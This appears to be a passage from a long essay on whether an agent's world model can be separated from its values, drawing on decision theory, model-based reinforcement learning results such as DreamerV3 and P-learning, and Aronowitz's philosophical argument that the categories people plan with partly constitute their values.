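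Even this design needs a safeguard. If the cat walks to the bowl and assumes that the step will be optimal, Bayes' rule raises its probability of being fed from 0.8 to 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.97. The cat has treated its assumption of success as evidence that the bowl is full. Millidge and colleagues explain that agents that reason this way take too many risks, because they assume the world will behave as they need it to. The usual remedy is to require the agent's forecast of the next state to match its model of the environment, so that assuming success can change only its actions.

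Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference maintains "a strict separation" between the model of the environment and the agent's goals, whereas active inference biases the model itself. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) adds that active inference does not need a strict separation between perception and control. Active inference has an advantage in exploration because its standard objective includes a bonus for actions that reduce uncertainty, while control as inference in its basic form only encourages random variation in behaviour.

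In Millidge and colleagues' version of active inference, the preferred probabilities enter the score for future plans, and the agent's inferences about its state are assumed to be approximately correct. They also show that if the designer instead puts the bias in the probability of an observation given the state, active inference becomes exactly equivalent to control as inference when the agent can fully observe its state. The same behaviour can therefore come from a description that mixes facts with preferences or from one that separates them.

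### One set of preferences, many probabilities

A theorem from decision theory supports a similar point about agents in general. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. A proposition's desirability therefore doesn't depend on how we divide up the possibilities it covers.

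Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out two results of Bolker's. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some combination of probabilities P and desirabilities U represents them. But usually many combinations do. If we set the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has a desirability of 0, then for a suitable number c, these represent the same preferences:

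P′ = P × (1 + cU) and U′ = U / (1 + cU)

For example, suppose the cat might get a feast, a snack or nothing. With c = 0.25, the two descriptions are:

| News | Probability, first description | Desirability, first description | Probability, second description | Desirability, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feast | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| Feast or snack | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.57 |
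| Snack | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feast or nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Snack or nothing | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.625 | −0.8 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

The first cat considers a feast and an empty bowl equally likely. The second thinks a feast is three times as likely as an empty bowl, but hates an empty bowl more than the first cat does. Both have the same order of preference, so nobody could tell them apart by their preferences about this news.

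The freedom is limited because the factor 1 + cU must be positive for every proposition, which restricts c. Two equally desirable possibilities have the same factor, so their relative probability is fixed. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, c has to be 0 and the probabilities are unique. Leonard Savage's older theory also determines them, because it uses more preferences. It asks the agent to rank every describable gamble, including impossible ones such as a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions another way to determine the probabilities, which is to add the agent's judgements about which of two things is more probable.

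### Descriptions and mechanisms

The theorem is about what can be inferred from an agent's preferences alone. It doesn't show that beliefs and desires are the same thing, or that a neutral world model is impossible. Someone who knows only the area of a room can't work out its length and width, but the room still has both. Similarly, if the robot keeps its transition probabilities in one file and its rewards in another, an engineer can open the first and see whether it contains 0.25 or 0.375.

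Prediction also gives a reason to prefer one set of probabilities. Suppose the bowl contains a feast a quarter of the time, a snack half the time and nothing a quarter of the time. The average prediction loss is 1.04 for the first cat's probabilities and 1.11 for the second's, so training on prediction would favour the first, whatever the cat wanted. The two cats would also behave differently if someone replaced their goals with a new reward that depends on whether the bowl is empty, and left their probabilities unchanged. The first would act on a 0.25 probability that the bowl is empty, and the second on 0.125.

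Even a unique description would not prove that an agent has separate parts for knowledge and values. A network that maps camera images directly to actions might satisfy all of Savage's axioms. An observer could then calculate exactly one set of probabilities for it, even if no part of the network stored them and no engineer could change its goal without retraining the whole network. To find out whether an agent's knowledge and values are separate, researchers have to look inside the agent, or change one of the two and see whether the other stays the same.

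## What reward adds to a world model, and what many goals force it to learn

The Dreamer agents learn from both their inputs and their rewards, so researchers can remove either signal from training to see how much the agent depended on it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues did this with the third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

### Removing one signal at a time

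DreamerV3 compresses each input, such as a video frame, into a latent state. From this state, its world model reconstructs the input and predicts the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the next latent state. Normally, errors in each of these tasks change how the network forms its latent states.

Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions of Dreamer on 14 varied tasks. One learned its latent states without using errors in reward and value prediction, and the other without using reconstruction errors. They found that Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction, whereas MuZero and many other earlier algorithms rely on reward and value prediction. A later version of the paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

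A likely reason is that rewards are often rare. To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, an agent has to discover a sequence of 12 items in an episode of up to 36,000 steps. Few of those steps bring a reward, but the model can learn from reconstructing every frame. Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a planned series of easier tasks.

This is good evidence that a neutral training signal can be the better way to form latent states, even for an agent that has a goal from the start. It isn't evidence about neutral data, because Dreamer collected its experience with a policy that was learning to seek reward, and reward therefore still influenced which parts of a game the model was trained on.

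### Better predictions and worse decisions

Reconstruction also has the drawback of forcing all the information in an observation through the model's hidden state, as *MuDreamer* (2024) points out in proposing a version of Dreamer without it. Hafner and colleagues write that complex 3D environments contain details unnecessary for control, which calls for strong pressure to simplify the latent state. In a game with a static background, a single pixel may matter, so the pressure has to be weak. Earlier versions of Dreamer needed different settings for the two cases. DreamerV3 applies a small fixed pressure and turns it off wherever the latent states are already predictable enough. This works across more than 150 tasks, but engineers still chose how much detail was worth keeping. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats such choices as normal, since a model only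 has to capture properties relevant to its purpose.

A model can also have a low average loss but predict poorly in places that matter for the task. Suppose the household robot's record contains 990 steps in the living room and 10 at the kitchen door. Model A gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.95 in the living room but only 0.2 at the door. Model B gives it 0.9 everywhere. Model A has the lower average loss, 0.067 compared with 0.105. But a robot that plans with model A predicts that the kitchen door will stay shut, so it may never go for the food.

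Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They found that better next-step prediction did not always lead to better control. Value-equivalent models are one response, because their training uses reward to identify which mistakes matter, such as a mistake about the kitchen door for a robot that seeks food.

With a different goal, different mistakes would hurt the agent's performance. A robot that has to fetch food, find laundry and report on the television can get fewer things wrong than one that only fetches food. Several recent theorems make this idea precise by showing what an agent must have learned if it succeeds under many conditions or at many goals.

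### One goal under changing conditions

Even a single goal can require detailed knowledge if conditions change. In the building where lit rooms often lead to rooms with food, a robot can do well by following the light. If someone then turns on all the lights, the robot needs to know whether light brings food or the people who stock the rooms also leave lights on. A causal model represents which variables affect which, so it can predict what happens after an intervention like this.

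Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which adapts well enough to such changes must have learned a causal model. To illustrate their method, suppose the robot earns 1 for guessing correctly whether a room it won't enter has food, and the usual chance of food is 0.3. An experimenter tells the robot that she will leave the room alone with probability *q* and otherwise put food in it. The chance of food is now 0.3*q* + (1 − *q*), which falls to 0.5 when *q* is about 0.71. The best robot guesses "food" below that point and "no food" above it, so the experimenter can find the switching point and calculate the 0.3 from the robot's guesses alone. To learn whether light affects food, she repeats the test with the light forced on and sees whether the switching point moves.

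For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, the agent's decisions reveal both the causal structure and the probabilities. The agent must make the best decision under every mixture of such interventions, and the best decision must depend on the conditions. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak causal links may be missing.

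The theorem assumes that the agent's decision can't influence the variables its utility depends on (utility here plays the role of reward), which limits the result considerably. It covers guessing whether a distant room has food, but not going there to get it. It also assumes that the agent's utility stays the same, so it covers new conditions but not new goals.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

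Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn to agents that act on their surroundings and receive many goals. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other;
- the transition probabilities don't change.

A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its depth. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ (delta) measures how far the agent may fall short.

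The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on a transition probability. Suppose the household robot has to drive at the kitchen door ten times, and gets through on average nine times in ten. It can succeed either by turning left first and then getting through at most *k* times, or by turning right first and then getting through more than *k* times. Turning right succeeds with probability 0.74 when *k* is 8, but only 0.35 when *k* is 9. A robot that maximizes its chance of success therefore turns right when *k* is 8 and left when *k* is 9. Someone who knows nothing about the door can infer from this switch that the robot's chance of getting through on each attempt is between 0.84 and 0.93. More attempts narrow the range, and similar bets about other actions in other places recover the rest of the model.

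If P is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With goals up to depth 101, the error for the kitchen door is at most 0.042 for an optimal agent and at most 0.06 for an agent with only half the best possible success rate. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if the goals it can pursue are long enough.

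The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a transition happens one time in a thousand, the same optimal agent could be wrong by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. It could treat the event as impossible and still be within the bound.

Agents with only immediate goals don't have to learn transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal has to be achieved on the very next step, even perfect choices don't usefully narrow down those probabilities. Suppose a robot that wants to be in the kitchen on the next step chooses the left door over the right. This suggests that the left door is more likely to get it there, but the chances could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The robot needs only the ranking until it has to weigh repeated attempts against each other, which requires the actual probabilities.

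They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. For deterministic agents, the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

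These results establish that the information is in the agent's policy but, as Richens and colleagues note, not how the agent uses it, for example whether it plans. The theorem shows that competence at many goals requires a world model. It leaves open whether a world model requires goals, so it doesn't support the claim that evaluation comes first. The agents in the experiment learned from a record of random behaviour, so their data were neutral.

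### From Q-values back to transition probabilities

Q-learning adjusts an agent's value estimates, called Q-values, until they fit the environment. The agent never stores transition probabilities, but its Q-values depend on them. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, P-learning, that uses this dependence to recover the probabilities. P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and starts with a guess about the probabilities. It calculates what each Q-value would be if the guess were right, compares this with the agent's actual Q-value, and changes the guess to reduce the difference. The method also needs the agent's policy and the reward for each goal.

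With one goal, the answer may not be unique, as with the swapped kitchen and pantry doors. Suppose the library and the study are both two steps from the food, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. With γ = 0.9, entering either room is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so a door in the hall with a Q-value of 0.81 could lead to either room.

A second goal can show where the door leads. Suppose the robot also learns to reach a lamp in the library, and the study is next to the library. For this goal, entering the library is worth 1 and entering the study is worth 0.9. If the Q-value for the door is 0.9, the door leads to the study. If the door leads sometimes to one room and sometimes to the other, a Q-value of 0.93 means it leads to the library with probability 0.3, because 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93.

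Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals are enough when the Q-values are exact and the number of states is finite:

- If each action always has the same result, one goal is enough for almost every possible assignment of rewards. The library and the study are an exception because they tie, and small random changes to the rewards would break the tie.
- If an action could lead to any state, there must in general be at least as many goals as states.
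- If each action has only N possible results and we know which they are, N − 1 goals are enough for almost every assignment of rewards.

More experience with one goal can't always replace a second goal. For any number of states from four upwards, there are environments in which no single reward is enough to identify the transition probabilities, even given the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

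In experiments, a few goals were often enough to recover the dynamics. In a grid of four rooms, P-learning recovered them almost perfectly from one goal when movement was reliable, from four when wind sometimes moved the agent, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported. In another test, an agent had learned to bring the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at goals the agent had never had, such as rotating the joints at a chosen speed.

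The most relevant test of neutrality used a simulated car in a valley. Letcher and colleagues gave one agent four goals that concerned only the car's position, and another agent four goals that concerned only its velocity. The models they extracted from the two agents were nearly the same, about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

Some of this agreement may come from the method. The two models also shared most of their errors, which suggests that the network design or the extraction procedure influenced both. The theory doesn't guarantee that four goals are enough for the arm or the car, whose states vary continuously. With too few goals, P-learning's answer can depend on its starting guess, so a network that favours simple, smooth dynamics may have filled the gaps correctly without help from the agent's Q-values. But the agents' knowledge clearly mattered. When Letcher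 and colleagues varied the size of the arm's network, the agents that earned more reward almost always had more accurate models.

### Changing one thing in a value function's input

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) look for knowledge in an agent with a single reward function. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. It learns a policy and a value function but no explicit world model.

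Their method, counterfactual analysis, changes one feature of a situation, keeps everything else the same and compares the value estimates. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. If the value function had learned only that diamonds go with reward, adding a diamond should raise the estimate whether or not the agent has the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues wrote down the order of values they would expect from a network that had learned the rules, then counted how often the estimates matched it:

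| Expected pattern | Cases that matched |
|---|---|
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe is worth more than any combination that lacks one or both | 96% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe is worth more than any combination that lacks one or both | 88% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99% |
| Visible water adds most value when the agent is thirsty and in poor health | 82% |
| Visible food adds most value when the agent is hungry and in poor health | 83% |

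These results show that the value function combines facts in sensible ways. They are weaker evidence of a world model than P-learning provides, because a network can learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together are valuable without being able to predict what happens when the agent uses the pickaxe. The tests also came from one training run, and most used situations just before the agent succeeded.

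Training on a single reward can make a fact hard to detect in an agent's value estimates. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but the value function usually gave situations with stone a lower estimate when the agent had the pickaxe than when it did not. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the way the network uses the inventory. Each achievement is rewarded only once, so a full inventory is a sign that little reward remains. When they replaced the agent's early-game possessions with late-game ones, the estimate fell in both early and late scenes in 89 per cent of cases. The network may have learned what the pickaxe does, but the pickaxe's usefulness affects the estimate less than having fewer rewards left does. A second goal that rewarded every piece of stone would make that usefulness much easier to detect.

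### Different origins, same content

A world model learned from reward can therefore have nearly the same content as one learned without it. Suppose one household robot learns its transition probabilities by prediction alone, and another learns them from rewards for thousands of errands. If the errands are varied enough, both robots may end up with a probability of 0.9 for the kitchen door and similar probabilities for everything else. Someone who examined only the finished models couldn't then tell which robot had been trained with reward. The second robot's goals may also be as easy to replace as the first's.

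Reward can shape every part of a model, as critics of neutrality argue, without making its categories depend on the agent's present goals. But a model's usefulness for new goals doesn't prove that it formed without values, as defenders might claim, because reward-free exploration is not the only way to get such a model. Exploration can prepare an agent for many goals before it has any, but theorems about general agents show that learning to succeed at many goals can produce the same knowledge.

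The argument depends on how the goals vary. A thousand errands to fetch different foods from the same fridge would teach the second robot little about the rest of the house. On the other hand, none of the arm's four goals was about the speed of its joints, but the agent had to take speed into account because it determines where the fingertip will be next. Letcher and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that a few goals about some variables tend to produce an accurate model of all the variables that depend on one another.

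### Parts of the world that no goal touches

Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers only the variables that affect the agent's utility, directly or through other variables. If the colour of the cellar walls affects nothing the robot cares about, the robot can adapt perfectly without representing it. But the robot does need to represent the cellar itself if it contains the fuse box, because a blown fuse would stop the fridge and spoil the food.

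Richens and colleagues' later theorem seems to cover the whole environment only because its goals do. The observer can find out how likely the cellar door is to stick only by offering the robot bets on that door. A robot that has never had a goal involving the cellar or a reason to pass through it could be excellent at everything else and know nothing about the door.

The room with the television shows how much one extra goal can add. If none of the robot's goals concerns the screen, all 1,000 patterns have the same value for every goal, so P-learning could not learn the order of the patterns from any number of such goals. Suppose the robot also gets a reward when pattern 7 appears. If the patterns come in random order, this only separates pattern 7 from the other 999. If they come in a fixed, repeating order, a pattern that appears *d* steps before pattern 7 has a value roughly proportional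 to 0.9 to the power of *d*. Every pattern then has a different value, so one goal is enough in principle to reveal the whole sequence. In practice, the differences soon become too small for any network to estimate, since the value 500 steps before pattern 7 is about 10⁻²³ times the value at pattern 7.

Cifuentes extends his theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in. He notes that the result seems strange, because even if every state looks the same, an agent that is nearly optimal at all the goals must have learned the underlying transition probabilities. The result holds because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it doesn't need to know the underlying world. For example, a robot whose goals all concern its camera images might achieve them all without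 representing whether the milk behind the fridge door has gone off.

A model trained only on prediction also has gaps, but in different places. It would learn the fixed order of the television patterns, but might miss a rare fault in the kitchen door that a robot with many errands would have to learn. The two kinds of model agree only on the parts of the world that matter to the goals and that also reduce prediction loss enough to be learned.

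For an agent with a simple table of Q-values, P-learning can reveal which parts of the dynamics the agent's goals leave undetermined. Letcher and colleagues prove that the recovered model keeps part of its starting guess in those parts, so an engineer could run the method twice from different guesses and compare the results. If the two models match for the kitchen but differ for the cellar, the Q-values don't determine what happens in the cellar, and the engineer should collect more data there before sending the robot down.

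## Values in the way possibilities are divided

A robot that knows the whole house still needs a question to plan with, such as whether to go to the kitchen or the cellar, or whether to go somewhere lit or somewhere dark. Aronowitz argues that for people, such questions contain values of their own, which can differ from anything the person currently finds rewarding. If she is right, a complete list of a person's values must take into account how that person divides up the world.

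### Masha's dinner

Masha, the woman who cooks for her sister, grew up in an observant Jewish household and sincerely followed religious law. She later became an atheist. Her thoughts, feelings and speech are now secular, and she rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy. But she still plans by the old distinctions. Her days begin at sunset, she sets Shabbat apart from the rest of the week, and at lunchtime she asks herself whether to have meat or dairy.

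The question can change what she eats. Suppose she has four dishes to choose from and would enjoy them this much:

| | Spicy | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 10 | 2 |
| Dairy | 6 | 7 |

Suppose also that she picks the category with the higher average and then the best dish in it. If she asks "meat or dairy?", meat averages 6 and dairy 6.5, so she eats the mild dairy dish, worth 7. If she has the same tastes but asks "spicy or mild?", spicy averages 8 and mild 4.5, so she eats the spicy meat dish, worth 10.

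Aronowitz is interested in the state space a person uses for a particular decision. It can leave out distinctions that are in the person's world model. For example, Masha knows which dishes are spicy even when she doesn't ask, and someone can know what jai alai is and never wonder whether to play it.

Her target is the view that to value something is to receive reward when it is present or doing well. On that view Masha's values are entirely secular, and her categories are merely out of date. Her argument against it comes to this:

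1. People's state spaces contain information about values that we can't derive from what currently rewards them (informational divergence).
2. This information is not random, but has understandable causes in people's surroundings and history (causal divergence).
3. If state spaces were a "mere reflection" of values located elsewhere, current reward would account for them, and it doesn't.
4. The best explanation is that state spaces are part of what valuing consists in (partial constitution).

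### Two agents in one hedge maze

Mere reflection is the right account of some agents. Imagine engineers who fix an agent's reward first and then look for the state space that will earn the most. Aronowitz takes a measure for this from Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. The value of a representation *c* is:

VOR(c) = U(plan made with c) − C(c)

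U is how well the plan turns out in the real world, and C is the mental effort of thinking with *c*. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to move a coffee table and leaves the couch out of their plan. The plan looks faultless, but they back into the couch when they follow it, so the representation gets a low U.

Now put two agents in the same hedge maze. One has to find its way out and the other has to trim the hedges. With invented numbers, their options are:

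| Agent | Representation | U | C | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Floor plan | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Navigator | Map of hedge heights | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Navigator | Full 3-D model | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Trimmer | Floor plan | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Trimmer | Map of hedge heights | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Trimmer | Full 3-D model | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The engineers give the navigator a floor plan and the trimmer a map of heights. Someone who found only the two maps could guess which agent each belonged to, so the categories reveal the goals. But the engineers derived the categories from the goals, much as bisimulation uses reward to determine which states to merge. Anyone who knows the reward, the maze and the costs can predict the map, so the map adds no further information about what the agent values. Aronowitz accepts this description of such agents.

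Inferring an agent's goal from its map also has limits, because one state space can be the best choice for many different rewards. An agent that wants to reach the exit and a guard that wants to stop visitors from reaching it could both use the same floor plan. The categories indicate what the goal is about, but not which outcome the agent prefers.

### What people leave out when they plan

Ho and colleagues tested whether people simplify according to the formula. In their first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 on-screen mazes, each with seven obstacles. The model subtracts 1 point for every obstacle a person takes into account and 1 point for every step to the goal. An obstacle is therefore worth including only if planning around it saves more than one step. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of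 the obstacles the model included.

Because people might just remember the obstacles they passed, a second set of mazes contained obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but were far from the best route. This time, 78 people saw the obstacles only before they began to move, and later chose which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The model predicted their accuracy and their confidence.

Two control groups did no planning. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns during an unrelated task, and 80 others followed a trail of crumbs along a path that an earlier participant had taken. Their answers didn't fully account for what the planners remembered, and adding the model still improved the prediction. The researchers also compared the model with ten other explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the path. When they combined all of these in one analysis, removing the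 model caused the largest or second-largest loss of accuracy on each of nine measures.

This is good evidence that a person's current goal shapes the picture they plan with, as in the hedge maze. But the experiments concern a temporary simplification. Every obstacle was on the screen or available on request, so participants could have ignored an obstacle in one maze and used it in the next. A person's stored world model could have neutral categories even if each plan used only a few of them.

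The study also has two limits as evidence about state spaces. Ho and colleagues kept the list of states fixed and simplified only the transition probabilities, by leaving out the effects of some obstacles. Aronowitz extends their formula to the list itself. Ho and colleagues also don't establish how people find a good simplification. Their computer checked all 128 combinations of seven obstacles, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. People must use a method that takes less computation, and such a method may rely on habits that no longer fit their goals.

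### Categories that current goals do not explain

Aronowitz's main evidence for divergence comes from research on how people divide continuous experience into events. In a standard test, people watch a video and press a button whenever one event ends and another begins. Nearly everyone marks certain boundaries, such as the moment somebody walks indoors. Others vary with culture or the individual, for instance with what a person finds surprising.

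Language is one possible source of variation. *Event segmentation* (Gerwien and von Stutterheim, 2018) compared French and German speakers. French often needs a new verb when a moving object changes direction, while German can describe the whole movement with one verb. Flecken's examples in *Event construal in L1 and L2* translate roughly as "a ball rolls and descends the stairs" in French and "a ball rolls down the stairs" in German.

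In the first experiment, people described short clips of moving figures. In the second, new groups watched the clips without describing them and pressed a button at each change of activity. The researchers recorded whether each person pressed it at least once during a clip. When the figure changed direction, French speakers were more likely to use more than one statement in the first experiment and to press the button in the second. When the figure kept going the same way, the two language groups did not differ reliably.

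*Forming Event Units in Language and Cognition* (Lee, Ünal and Papafragou, 2024) found no such effect in a similar comparison. People described clips such as a woman running into a phone booth. Turkish speakers used more than one clause in 64 per cent of their descriptions, and English speakers in 6.6 per cent. But when 39 other Turkish speakers and 38 other English speakers did the button test, the Turkish speakers marked a boundary in 50 per cent of cases and the English speakers in 44 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, people chose a picture of either one or two things happening. Turkish speakers chose two 65 per cent of the time and English speakers 66 per cent.

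The results are compatible, because the running and the entering happened together in these clips, and the French–German effect appeared only when a figure changed direction. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that differences in grammar generally lead to differences in how people divide events.

The first step of the argument has a more serious problem. A French speaker who marks a new event when the ball reaches the stairs may care no more about stairs than a German speaker does. The experiment supports the claim that something other than current goals influences people's categories, but informational divergence requires the categories to carry information about *values*, and these boundaries don't appear to carry any.

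Aronowitz has other examples that fit better. She cites the philosopher Charles Mills, who describes how white people's inattention keeps the situation of non-white people, and its history, out of view. If a group consistently fails to draw the distinctions that would reveal an injustice, that suggests something about what its members care about. But this work is qualitative, and it would be hard to rule out that the members' current rewards explain their inattention.

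Masha's case would be the clearest evidence, because her categories match her former values and conflict with her present ones. Aronowitz says she knows of no attempt to test whether past values survive in people's categories. She infers that they do from findings that memory stores event boundaries and that stored memories often fail to update when new information arrives. Researchers could test the idea more directly by asking people who have left a religion with dietary rules to sort meals into groups, then comparing their groupings with those of people who never followed such rules.

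She also gives reasons why a sensible mind might keep old categories. Changing them takes effort, because a person has to translate what they already know. If new values produced new categories, which then produced newer values, a small mistake could grow into a catastrophic one. And somebody who returns to their earlier values will need the old categories again. These are plausible explanations for why categories would change later than values, but they would apply equally to categories unrelated to values, such as a retired postman's habit of thinking in delivery routes.

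### Is a leftover habit a value?

If Masha's division does come from her former faith, the defender of mere reflection can no longer claim that current reward explains her categories, but can still call the division a habit. The division affects her dinner, but that alone doesn't make it a value, since a false belief about what is in the fridge would affect her dinner too.

Also, a category by itself marks things only as different, not as better or worse. A cook who keeps kosher asks "meat or dairy?" to keep the two apart, someone with a milk allergy asks it for medical reasons, and a rebellious teenager might ask it in order to mix them. We have to know Masha's history to work out that her category favours separation.

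Aronowitz has a better case when a distinction is missing. Hamza values birds and always picks the option he thinks will help them most. When he buys windows, he divides them into single-pane and double-pane, and chooses double-pane because those are slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he doesn't use this fact when dividing up his options, and he ends up with windows that are worse for birds than others he could have bought.

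One such mistake might be an oversight. But if Hamza consistently plans without the distinctions that matter to birds, she would call him ambivalent, because he explicitly values birds but leaves these distinctions out of his state space. She cites the philosopher Jeffrey Seidman, who argues that caring about someone partly consists in attending to their interests. This is persuasive, because we would doubt the devotion of a friend who knew we used a wheelchair but never considered stairs when choosing a restaurant.

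Hamza's case suggests that drawing certain distinctions is necessary for caring fully about something. Applying partial constitution to Masha also requires that drawing them can be enough for caring a little. Zaid's case tests that claim. He doesn't care about birds, but he spends a lot of time with his brother, who does, and gradually picks up his brother's ways of dividing the world. On the simple reward view, Zaid has acquired categories that are no use to him and should drop them. On Aronowitz's view, he has acquired a reason to start caring about birds, because it is better to have coherent values and he can get them by changing either his categories or what he cares about. She says she isn't sure this verdict is intuitive.

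Aronowitz's view has the uncomfortable implication that someone who grew up sorting people by caste, and has since rejected the system, would have some reason to care about caste again. Aronowitz can answer that such a reason need not be decisive, and that we may ask whether the source of a category deserves our trust. But then the weight of the reason depends mostly on our judgement of the source, and a person could make that judgement without treating the category as a value.

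When Masha notices the question she has been asking, she might laugh and order whatever she likes best, in which case "habit" seems the right word. If she is instead reluctant to put cheese on her burger, the old value has survived, but her reluctance is a negative reaction, so a theory based on reward could count it too. Her case supports a distinct kind of value only if the division matters to her in some way that neither outcome captures.

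If categories count as part of an agent's values, they can't be independent of those values, so neutral categories are impossible for people by definition. That wouldn't imply that people must care about something before they can learn to tell meat from dairy. The other sense of neutrality, replaceable goals, faces a problem whether or not we call categories values. Masha replaced her goals without rebuilding her state space, and as a result she loses 3 points of enjoyment at dinner in the invented menu.

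### Ideal agents and second-hand robots

Aronowitz says that her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents. Jeffrey's decision theory is partition invariant because of how it averages desirabilities. If the two meat dishes are equally likely, "meat" is worth 6, and it is still worth 6 if Masha subdivides those dishes by the colour of the plate. Leonard Savage's theory isn't partition invariant, so the choice of state space might matter even in some theories of ideal choice.

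Partition invariance wouldn't be enough to get Masha the best dinner. If she compares only "meat" and "dairy", she correctly finds that dairy has the higher average and misses the dish worth 10. An ideal agent avoids this because comparing all four dishes takes it no time or effort.

In the hedge maze, the agents' choice of model depends on the penalty for computation. If that penalty fell to a sixth of its size, the full 3-D model would be worth 10 − 1 = 9 to both agents. The navigator's floor plan would be worth about 8.7, and the trimmer's map of heights about 8.3. Both agents would then use the full model, and nobody could infer their goals from their categories. Agents with more computing power may therefore need to fit their categories to their goals less closely, although any agent that engineers can build has limited computing power.

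Whether a limited artificial agent's categories reflect its values depends on where the categories come from. If engineers derive them from the current reward, the categories merely reflect that reward. If engineers supply a default, such as the grid of pixels in a video game, the categories are independent of the reward, and we can infer little about anybody's values from them. Other agents inherit categories from an earlier goal.

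Suppose Anna bought her household robot second-hand from a family that kept separate dishes for meat and dairy. The family's reward function penalised mixing the dishes, so the robot's planner learned to distinguish meat plates from dairy plates in every kitchen task. Anna deletes the penalty, but the robot still plans with the old division and sometimes walks past a clean plate to fetch one from the other cupboard.

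This seems to meet Aronowitz's conditions. The family's rules, not Anna's reward, explain the division, and the division reveals a good deal about those rules. By Aronowitz's argument, the robot still partly values keeping meat and dairy apart. Many people will find that hard to believe of a robot, but they then need to explain why Masha is different.

Unlike the categories of Anna's robot, Masha's may be able to change what she finds rewarding. Aronowitz believes that people can learn values this way, when their surroundings alter their state space, which then changes their reward system. The robot's reward changes only when Anna or an engineer changes it, however long the robot plans with the old categories. On this account, an inherited category could be part of valuing in an agent that adjusts its rewards to fit its categories, but only an outdated part of the world model in an agent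 that doesn't.

### Choosing categories before the task is known

The value of a representation depends on a known goal. An agent that expects tasks it can't yet foresee needs another standard for deciding which distinctions to keep, and Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose one. They start from empowerment, an existing measure of how many different future situations an agent can reliably bring about through its actions. Their version, representational empowerment, applies this to changes in the agent's own model, such as adding or removing a category:

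representational empowerment = the largest possible value of I(edits; resulting model)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about the resulting model by knowing the edits. The agent's score is the highest value of I it could get from any way of choosing its edits. If four possible edits reliably produce four different models, the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the result is the same whatever the agent does, the score is 0.

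This definition doesn't refer to goals, but it also counts differences that don't matter. The four models might differ only in their label for the fridge, and they would still count as different. Dai and colleagues use a second version, which counts two models as different only if they allow the agent to achieve different goals. If all four models achieve the same goals, the score falls to 0. If two of them also allow the robot to find laundry, the score is 1 bit. The second version can distinguish useful categories from useless ones because somebody has supplied a set of goals to test them against.

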